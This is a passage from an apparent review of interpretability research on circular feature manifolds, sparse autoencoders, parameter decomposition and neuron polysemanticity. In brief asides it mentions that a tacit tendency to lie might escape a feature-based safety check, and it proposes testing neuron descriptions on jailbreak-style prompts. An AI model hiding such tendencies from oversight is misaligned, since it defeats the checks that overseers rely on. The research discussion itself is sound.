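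Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles by intervening on them while the models did this kind of arithmetic with days and months. If a model computes with the circle, moving its representation of Monday to Tuesday's position should change its answer to "two days after Monday" from Wednesday to Thursday. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks for both models. They also found that the models represent time as continuous, so positions between two days have a meaning. This is causal evidence, but only for a task that suits a circle unusually well. A model might not use the circle when it reads that a meeting is on Tuesday.

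### Other curved shapes

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more shapes in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. For each property, they wrote a template, such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", filled in many values, and recorded the activation at the last token.

| Property | Shape of the activations |
|---|---|
| Day of the week | circle |
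| Temperature, age | line, often curved |
| Year | helix |
| Colour | bowl, with hue running around it |

They then steered the model along these shapes. They found the average activation for each of several ranges of values, marked 5 to 10 evenly spaced points between neighbouring averages, and shifted the model's activation to each point in turn. As they moved along the temperature curve, for instance, the probabilities that the model would continue with "freezing", "chilly", "warm" or "burning" changed smoothly and predictably.

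The steering shows that these regions of activation space affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the curve is a single unit. A model's output probabilities vary smoothly with its activations, so a gradual move from a "Wednesday" direction to a separate "Thursday" direction would also change the answer gradually.

Position in a line of text is another quantity of this kind. Bhalla and colleagues cite *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study by Gurnee and colleagues of how a language model counts characters to place line breaks. Unlike the days of the week, the character count does not cycle, so its manifold is a curve with two ends.

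Storing a count along a curve takes at least one more dimension than storing it along a straight line, but it lets later layers pick out a particular count. If a model stored the count as a length along one direction, a dot product could be used to detect that the count was above 40, but no dot product could be highest at exactly 40, because along a straight line it either keeps rising or keeps falling. If the counts lie along an arc around the origin, the dot product with the direction of the point for 40 is highest at that point and falls off on both sides.

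### Linear and one-dimensional

Researchers at first disagreed about whether circles like these refute the linear representation hypothesis. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Behaving linearly requires two things:

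- **Composition as addition:** the network represents several features together by adding their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** the network represents a stronger version of a feature by a longer vector in the same direction.

A circle of days can meet both requirements. The vector for "Tuesday" adds to the vectors for everything else in the text. A stronger "Tuesday" is a longer vector at the same angle, and a different day is a vector at a different angle. Olah compares such a feature to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. A probe for Tuesday still works because Tuesday has its own direction.

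Olah considers the second claim much more important. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability work can continue with small changes, but if vectors don't add and scale in this way, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense.

The Anthropic note also warns against treating a clean circle in a plot as the whole feature. Neighbouring months on a single circle have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so a later layer could easily confuse them. A network can separate them by adding dimensions. If it adds a second circle that the months go around twice a year and a third that they go around three times, with equal weight on all three circles, the similarity of neighbouring months falls to 0.46. Someone who plotted only the first circle might dismiss the other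 two as noise.

In the same calculation for the seven days, three equally weighted circles give every pair of days the same similarity, −1/6. The days are then as distinct as seven separate features could be, and the distances between them don't reflect the calendar, yet one of the planes still contains a perfect circle in calendar order. Finding a plane with a circle in it is therefore weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if that plane accounts for more of the variation than other planes do, because neighbouring days are then closer together than distant ones.

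Olah doubts that the number of dimensions alone is enough to decide what counts as one feature, since a set of one-dimensional features can probably describe any manifold. He suggests looking for continuity instead. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single continuous feature.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

If manifolds are the units, the latents of a sparse autoencoder are poorly suited to finding them, because each latent has only one direction. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an autoencoder must still preserve the geometry of activations to reconstruct them well, and they asked how it spreads a manifold over its latents.

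In the best case, called capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold, using no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle. Latents can't have negative strengths, but an offset makes negative coordinates possible. With the offset at (−1, −1) and two latents at right angles, the strengths 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ reproduce every point on a circle of radius 1. Monday, at θ = 0, has strengths 2 and 1, and Wednesday has 0.78 and 1.97. The two latents represent the day jointly, and neither is meaningful alone.

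The alternative is for latents to tile the manifold, each covering part of it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution. For the circle of days, the three outcomes would look roughly like this:

| Outcome | Latents used for the circle | Latents active on one day | Relation between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | the same 2 each time | active together |
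| Shattering | about 7 | 1 | exclude one another |
| Dilution | many | several, some shared with the next day | mixed |

Shattering resembles the way some brain cells encode location. Each place cell in an animal's hippocampus fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, and together the cells cover the whole area. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 similarly cover the full circle of orientations, though with more overlap.

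Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with four present in each example. Autoencoders came closest to capturing the manifolds with an intermediate number of active latents. They shattered the manifolds when too few latents were active and diluted them when too many were.

The researchers trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. On the years manifold, some latents responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. On the days manifold,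 latents specialised in particular days.

These findings suggest another reason why autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn partly different latents. There are many equally good ways to tile a circle, and each training run may find a different one. Bhalla and colleagues found that different autoencoders' latents matched poorly in general, but that the autoencoders agreed closely when compared by their latents' activity on a single manifold. Tiling could also explain why steering with one latent often works badly, since pushing along one direction moves the activation off the curve.

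It also makes manifolds harder to find. Latents that cover distant parts of a circle don't point in similar directions, so the method that Engels and colleagues used can fail to group them. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of the other latents. This separated the latents for colours, days and temperature better than similarity of direction did, although the comparison used only three latents for each. It also found an unexpected manifold for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still consider the method an unreliable workaround to use until someone builds a tool that looks for manifolds directly.

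### Circles made from one-dimensional features

The main objection to manifolds as units is that ordinary one-dimensional features can also form circles if they are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using a small network that compresses a list of features and rebuilds it, the same kind used in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

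Their first experiment used twelve features that stood for the months, each either on or off in each document. Every document had a position in the year, and months near that position were more likely to be on. With the default settings and no noise, a document centred on January had January on with probability 0.95, February 0.91, March 0.62, April 0.12 and July less than 0.001. The network had to represent the twelve values in m dimensions. When m was less than six, it arranged the months in a circle. When m was between six and ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, as in the earlier toy models, and when m was twelve, it gave each month its own dimension.

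The explanation lies in the interference between features. Leaving out the ReLU and the bias, the network rebuilds feature i as

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j

where x is the list of features and each w is a direction. In the earlier toy models the second term was noise for the ReLU to remove. When features are correlated, it can be useful, because a mention of February is evidence that the document also mentions January. In the extreme case, where the data fit exactly in a plane and the twelve directions are evenly spaced, ‖wᵢ‖² is only 1/6. The other eleven months then supply five sixths of each month's reconstruction. The arrangement also needs much smaller weights than giving every feature a direction of length 1. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore encourages it.

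Prieto and colleagues found the same effect with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a large Wikipedia collection and trained a network to compress these lists into 1,000 dimensions. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they often occur with. "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas", but if a passage mentioned all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out. With enough dimensions, the directions representing the months again moved closer to right angles with each other.

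These networks only had to reproduce which words were present, so they didn't have to compute which month comes two months after another. A circle alone therefore doesn't show that a network computes with it. The setting also differs from a language model, because one passage can mention several months, whereas a language model's activation on the word "Monday" represents mainly one day. Prieto and colleagues came closer to a language model by training a small two-layer transformer to report which words had appeared so far. The months formed a circle there too, although that task is still not ordinary next-token prediction.

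Peng and colleagues defend atomic features against the manifold view. They embedded 366 dates, such as "February 29", with Gemini Embedding 2 and recovered the circular arrangement of the year from the strengths of twelve latents related to months, without using the latents' directions. They did the same for 374 colours with eight latents. Some of the texts and paintings that most strongly activated the colour latents were unrelated to the colour codes used in the test, which suggests that these latents respond to colour more generally.

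This shows that an autoencoder's latents can contain the shape even if their directions contribute nothing to it, but not that the latents are more basic than the shape. If each month's latent were active only for its own month, and always at the same strength, the twelve months would be equally far apart and nothing would make PCA arrange them in calendar order. The circle depends on strengths that vary gradually or overlap between neighbouring months, as one would also expect if the latents tiled a continuous manifold. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents by inspection, and they claim only that manifolds are consistent with atoms.

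### Telling the accounts apart

Correlations in the inputs can't explain every circular arrangement. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 1 gives 0, and another to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second arranged the cities in a map. A probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98.

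The researchers then removed either these shapes or everything else from the networks' representations of the inputs.

| What remained | Accuracy, compass directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the map or circles | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the map or circles | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The map and circles took up less than a tenth of the dimensions, yet most of the accuracy depended on them. Prieto and colleagues call the features that form these shapes value-coding, because they represent a quantity such as longitude. They distinguish them from presence-coding features, which represent whether something is there and form shapes only when the data are correlated and dimensions are scarce.

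Part of the remaining dispute is about terminology. Prieto and colleagues describe a circle in the modular addition network as two one-dimensional features, the sine and cosine of an angle. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, the circle is one irreducible feature, because the sine and cosine are not independent and no rotation of the axes makes them independent. The substantive question is whether a language model represents the days of the week in a circle because the words for the days are correlated or because a calculation requires the angle.

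Olah's test of continuity doesn't settle that question. A model with separate features for Tuesday and Wednesday could represent midnight on Tuesday by activating both at half strength, which also gives a point between them. On a circle of radius 1, that point would be 0.90 from the centre, and slightly larger strengths would put it on the circle.

Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether a shape follows the pattern in which features occur together or appears without such a pattern. This is hard to do for days of the week in ordinary text, because neighbouring days both occur together and follow one another in calculations. Training language models on altered text would distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could change the ordinary passages so that each day appears most often with the days three days before and after it, such as Monday with Friday and Thursday, while leaving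 questions such as "What is two days after Monday?" in calendar order. The circle should then run Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday if correlation produces it, and Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday if calculation does. A model might also learn both circles in different planes, in which case removing each in turn would show which one it uses to answer the questions.

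## The view that no single set of units is correct

Researchers can describe a circle of days of the week as seven overlapping directions, as two coordinates or as one feature with two dimensions, and all three descriptions can reproduce the same activations. Some researchers suspect that the same is true of networks in general. On their view, features belong to a description of the network, and the best description depends on the method that produces it and on what people want it for. Some descriptions are still worse than others, but several may be equally good, with nothing in the network to favor one over the rest.

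### Random directions

Early evidence for this view came from image networks. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues picked out the test images that activated a neuron most strongly, then did the same for random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. In both cases, the images seemed to share a recognisable property. They concluded that meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and that single neurons have no special status.

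But the top images can be misleading. Suppose four neurons detect dogs, wheels, faces and text, each with an activation of 10 when its object is present and 0 otherwise, and each picture contains one object. A random direction might have coefficients 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on these neurons. The activation along this direction is 8 for dogs, 4 for wheels or faces and 2 for text, so the top images all show dogs. Someone who saw only those images would mistake the mixture for a dog detector.

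Later researchers replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the parts of an image where each unit was active with human labels for objects, parts and textures. When they rotated a layer's axes, far fewer units matched a label, although a rotation removes no information. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and two co-authors found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did. The neurons' axes are therefore more interpretable than arbitrary ones, at least in these networks. But if random directions often look interpretable, looking interpretable is weak evidence that a direction is one of the network's own units.

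### Different seeds, different latents

Sparse autoencoders search for special directions, so they should do better than a random choice of directions. If a network has one correct set of features and the search works, two searches should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on identical data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

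The latents of an autoencoder have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights, which detect a feature, and once on the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

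Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in the small open language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia MLP from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that adding a few more autoencoders would still leave some unmatched.

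Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.1 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might never have thought of country abbreviations as a feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

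Those who believe in a correct set, who might be called realists, can cite the 42% overlap. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about ±0.04, so a match at 0.7 is practically impossible by chance. Realists can also attribute the differences between autoencoders to the training process. The autoencoder's loss has many local optima, settings that no small adjustment improves, and training from different starting points can end in different ones. Longer training increased the overlap, as one would expect if the shorter runs had stopped too early. Using fewer active latents also increased it, and autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those with a top-k rule.

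Larger dictionaries agreed less, even though a better instrument should come closer to the truth if realists are right. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues allows for this, because the number of atoms it guarantees can grow much more slowly than the dictionary. Many directions persist as dictionaries grow, which also favours the realists. Seed instability is therefore strong evidence against reading any one autoencoder's dictionary as the network's list of features, but weaker evidence that no such list exists.

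### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Even the latents that two autoencoders share might reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on networks with random weights.

The experiments used the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. Others kept the trained embeddings, which are the starting vectors for tokens, or used the model as it was before training. The control gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

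Each latent was scored in two steps. One language model wrote a description of it from examples, and a judge model then decided whether the tokens marked in passages fitted the description. For the larger models, scores were similar whether the autoencoder came from a trained or a random network, while the control scored close to chance. Common measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations were also similar for trained and random networks.

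A random network can produce such results because it still processes its input consistently. The word "the" starts from the same vector each time, and random weights turn it into vectors that tend to resemble one another. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for "the", and a judge can easily confirm the description "the word 'the'". The score measures whether a description predicts when a latent is active, not whether the network's training contributed to the latent.

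Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over distinct tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later latents responded to something more abstract than a particular word. In the random models, it stayed lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. The measure is crude, since a latent that fired equally on eight unrelated words would also score 3 bits.

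These results cast more doubt on the scores than on features. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. They had also tested the Arabic-script latent by removing it and checking which predictions got worse, a test that makes sense only for a network that has learned to predict text. A realist could add that the latents of a random network may describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even amplify sparse structure in their input, in which case the autoencoder has found real structure that the network was not trained to compute.

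### What each autoencoder can find

The latents depend on the autoencoder's design as well as on training data and random seeds. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each design builds in an assumption about the geometry of concepts and finds the concepts that fit it.

The argument starts from the encoder, which computes a list of numbers and then replaces it with the nearest permitted list. A ReLU encoder permits any list without negative numbers, so it turns (3, 1, −2) into (3, 1, 0). A top-k encoder with k = 1 also allows at most one non-zero number, so it turns the same list into (3, 0, 0). The permitted lists determine where in activation space each latent can be active, and a latent can be monosemantic only if that region fits the concept.

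With ReLU, a latent is active wherever w·x + b is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances 1, 2 and 3. A single latent can be active only for the concept at 1 or only for the concept at 3, but it can't be active only for the concept at 2. JumpReLU, which adds a learned threshold, has the same limitation.

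A top-k latent is active when its reading is among the k largest, so its boundaries depend on the other latents. Without biases, doubling an activation doubles every reading and leaves their order unchanged, so the same latents are active for all three concepts on the line. The design can therefore separate concepts by angle but not by distance.

| Design | Concepts it can separate | Latents active on each input |
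|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | those divided by a flat boundary | as many as pass the cut |
| Top-k | those at different angles | k |

The fixed k causes a further problem when concepts differ in their number of dimensions. A day of the week might need two latents and Arabic script only one, but a top-k autoencoder allows the same number for both. Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on artificial data and on activations from real models, and found that autoencoders missed concepts that did not fit the autoencoders' assumptions. Their new design, SpaDE, allows for boundaries that are not flat and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the others had missed.

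Sparse autoencoders share a more basic assumption, that concepts are directions. Bhalla and colleagues contrast this with methods that treat concepts as points. If a concept is a direction, its strength has no upper limit, so the possible reconstructions form a cone extending from the origin. If concepts are points, each activation is reconstructed as a weighted average of a few landmarks, so every reconstruction lies between them. The same curve through activation space could therefore be represented by a few directions that span it or by a series of landmarks along it.

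This is a strong argument against treating any one tool as neutral, but a weak one against the existence of a correct set of units, because Hindupur and colleagues recommend matching the autoencoder to the "true structure of the data". A realist can accept everything they found and compare the autoencoder designs to telescopes that detect different wavelengths. However, researchers would need to know how a network organises its concepts before they could choose the autoencoder that reveals them.

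### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raised a more general doubt in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (lsgos, 2024). He accepts that networks represent some properties as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent everything this way, so one could list all of a network's computation as meaningful features and the connections between them. Finding thousands of meaningful latents doesn't establish this, because some of the computation could remain unexplained.

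The objection rests on a distinction between explicit and tacit representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example is a chess program which, according to the designer of another program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description helps predict the program's moves, but the code contains no such rule. The habit results from how other rules interact. If some of a language model's habits are like this, a perfect list of its explicit features would not include them.

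Paulo and Belrose explain that some researchers hoped a full list of features would let them check safety properties, for instance that a model will never lie. This was one of the main hopes behind the search for features. If a tendency to lie were tacit, the list might contain no feature for lying, and the model would pass the check despite that tendency.

The chess program also suggests how a realist might answer. The program's parts are the rules in its code. Its tendency to move the queen early isn't one of them, but someone who understood how the rules interact could explain it. Smith's argument therefore counts against the idea that a list of features would include everything worth knowing about a network, but it leaves open whether the network has basic units. It also shows that researchers would need to understand how any such units interact, which is much harder than naming them.

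Cammarata would start with neurons, which the architecture already provides, rather than with a list of features. If most neurons are as interpretable as he believes, they are the units, and researchers can begin without a complete list.

Research groups have also moved away from full decomposition for reasons unrelated to this dispute. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) described a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a similar change at Anthropic for practical reasons, such as the need to monitor reasoning that models don't write down and to investigate misbehaviour.

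### Pieces of the weights

All the units considered so far are ways of dividing up a network's activations, and only neurons are also part of the mechanism that produces them. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field lacks a clear account of what the pieces of a computation are, and that deciding where one circuit ends and another begins is the real problem, not a detail to settle later. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such pieces by dividing up the network's weights instead.

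In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced the version called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which Linsefors, one of its developers, cites as evidence against superposition among MLP neurons. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, takes the dot product of its input with one direction, v, and writes the result along one output direction, u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can describe computations on features in superposition.

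The same matrix can be written as many different sums. Take a layer that passes two numbers on unchanged. It can be described as one piece that copies the first number and another that copies the second, or as two pieces that read and write along the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. On the input (s, 0), the first description needs only one piece and the second needs both. The copying pieces give the shorter description if every input is (s, 0) or (0, t), and the diagonal pieces do if every input lies on one of the diagonals. Choosing between the descriptions on this basis therefore requires knowing the inputs as well as the weights.

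VPD therefore looks for pieces of which the network needs only a few at a time. A separate network estimates the importance, g, of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can take any strength from nothing to full, and the model's output should barely change whatever the value. Training tries random values of r and also adversarial ones, which it chooses to do as much damage as possible. Penalties keep the importances low and discourage any single piece from being important too often, which helps to break up pieces that do several unrelated jobs.

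The unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination because removing them all at once is too easy a test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, though the network depends on each while the other is present. The stricter test also rules out a lookup table, a decomposition with a separate piece for each training text, where each piece gives the right output only for its own text. Such a table works if all the other pieces are off, but it fails when the adversary turns some of them back on.

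Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. The decomposition used about 10,000, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. Attention layers consist of several parallel heads that each determine which earlier tokens to draw information from, and researchers usually study these heads one by one. Using VPD, the researchers found a pair of subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Ablating one of the pair greatly reduced that attention, while ablating most others of its kind had little effect. In another experiment, they changed which emoticons the model predicted by editing the output direction of a single subcomponent by hand.

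The decomposition is still only an approximation:

| What the model runs on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Important subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The adversarial test reveals a larger weakness, which is that some combinations of pieces the method labels unimportant matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, and 25.3 after 160 steps.

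VPD keeps the idea of basic units but rejects the assumption that they are directions in activation space. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it makes fewer assumptions than a sparse autoencoder, because any combination of subcomponents is a set of weights that the original network could have had, whereas an autoencoder is a different kind of network that may do things the original cannot. They regard pieces that meet all their criteria as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

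Some evidence supports the realist reading. Parameter decomposition recovers the known mechanisms in toy models. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the other learned decompositions they tested used more units as their dictionaries grew. This stability is expected if the network has a definite set of pieces, although two decompositions could use the same number of pieces and still divide the weights differently.

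But the method involves choices that the network doesn't determine. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a piece is, don't claim that their penalties are the best ones, and don't know how much adversarial damage a good decomposition should withstand. Requiring too little robustness would let in spurious pieces, but requiring too much could rule out sensible ones, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects from parts of the network that are hardly involved. They suggest basing the standard on the ablations researchers want to perform and the inputs they want to use. They also propose a future version that would give either a short description with only the most important pieces or a longer, more accurate one, depending on what the reader needs. A realist can accept these choices as a matter of precision, as long as the pieces in the short description reappear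 in the long one. If a different standard of robustness produced different pieces, the choice of units would depend on the purpose.

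## Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, and later to dividing up the weights, largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. If most neurons don't, much of the reason for these methods disappears. The evidence for mixing goes back to two examples in *Zoom In*, a neuron and a circuit, but Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper, now rejects its interpretation of both.

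### The cat-and-car neuron and the dog neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues saw no resemblance between the two and concluded that the neuron detects both. According to a Chinese account of Cammarata's 2026 essay, the neuron instead detects V-shaped outlines and responds negatively to round shapes. The tests that Olah and colleagues ran on curve detectors would help to decide between these interpretations. If the newer one is right, a plain drawing of a V should excite the neuron, and a cat's face without that outline should not. The negative responses matter less in this network because ReLU sets them to zero before they reach later layers.

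Olah and Cammarata found the circuit in 2019. It starts from a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons that mainly detect dogs. They took this as superposition, with the network storing "car" across the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it. A made-up example with three dog neurons, each for a different kind of dog, shows how that could work:

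| Picture | Activations of the dog neurons | Sum | ReLU(sum − 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of dog | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Another kind of dog | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Car | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 |

A later neuron detects cars by adding the three activations and a bias of −4, although none of the three neurons is a car detector. This fails when two kinds of dog appear in the same place, because the sum is again 6, but that rarely happens.

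The superposition interpretation requires something like that later neuron, but Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination. In the new account, the car feature reached the dog neurons through ordinary generalisation and composition, and the network was not storing anything there. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print.

Unless a later part of the network recovers the car information from the dog neurons, the circuit is poor evidence that the network stores it there. The dog neurons still respond to cars, so labelling one of them "dog" will be wrong for some pictures. But the explanation of the mixture changes, and so does the reason for thinking that researchers must separate the concepts before they can follow what the network does.

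### The scores of 2023

Early measurements on language models seemed to confirm that interpreting neurons was hopeless. Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their one-layer transformer scored on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median score was 0. According to Cammarata, a 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. In the same year, the project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. By that test, 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

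Cammarata's 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B found a much higher figure than these results, with roughly 90% of neuron poles having one main job, but the models and the questions were different. Bricken and colleagues' transformer had only 512 neurons, and their example with four features and one neuron shows that training can favour a mixed neuron when neurons are scarce. Predicting a neuron's activation on each token is also harder than judging that it has one main job, and the audit scored each pole separately and allowed "small related offshoots". A fair comparison would apply the old tests to Qwen3-32B and the new ones to GPT-2 XL.

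*NeuronScope* (2026) still starts from the older view that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. Its method collects the texts that strongly activate a neuron, uses several AI agents to separate the patterns, and revises the descriptions by checking them against the neuron's actual activations. In three open models, the resulting descriptions matched activations better than those from single-pass methods. Part of the gain may come from the revision, but if listing several patterns helps even among strong activations, a single short label omits some of what the neuron responds to.

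### Phrases and contexts in small models

The most detailed evidence of mixing from that period comes from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues' *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that use at most k neurons, to detect more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With k = 1, the probe finds the best single neuron for a property. If a probe must use several neurons to detect a property well, the network may represent that property across them.

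One set of probes looked for 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together. Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from pairs that shared only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 examples would have taken the neuron for a detector of one German word stem.

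Gurnee and colleagues then found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed, much as the sum of the dog neurons picks out the car. Two-token phrases suit this scheme unusually well because only one can end at any given position, so the neurons never have to represent two at once. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

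It is better evidence than the car circuit because the neurons clearly have mixed responses and their combination has been shown to carry the information. But the researchers added up the three activations themselves. To show that the model uses the combination, they would need to find later neurons that take this sum as input. They also found indirect evidence in the early layers, roughly the first quarter of each network, where neurons have the large input weights and strongly negative biases predicted by a simple model of phrase detection in superposition.

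In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the context of a whole passage, such as French text or code in a particular programming language. One neuron fires on the keyword "return" only when the code is in Go, although many languages use it. In the 70-million-parameter model, switching off a single neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% and barely changed it in other contexts. In the largest model, the rise was only 0.2%, so that model depends much less on any one such neuron.

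They called these neurons apparently monosemantic and stressed that monosemanticity is hard to prove. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, which could be an error or a sign that the neuron represents a slightly broader concept. Any random sample of text could also miss a second, very rare trigger. Their results suggest that the amount of mixing depends on the layer, so an average over a whole network can hide the difference between layers with a lot of mixing and layers with very little.

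### Descriptions that change with the text

The answer also depends on which text is used to examine a neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer, suggested a different meaning in each of three data sets, including BookCorpus, a collection of books. Across four data sets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, according to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). "Neuron" here appears to mean a coordinate of the last layer's output vector, not a hidden unit of an MLP, and there is less reason to expect such a coordinate to have a meaning of its own.

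The same problem applies to MLP neurons, because a neuron's strongest examples can only show triggers that appear in the texts searched. testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results came from in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so testingthewaters proposed testing descriptions on gibberish, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron with a second trigger that occurred almost only in such prompts would appear monosemantic in an audit on ordinary text.

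### Reading what a neuron adds

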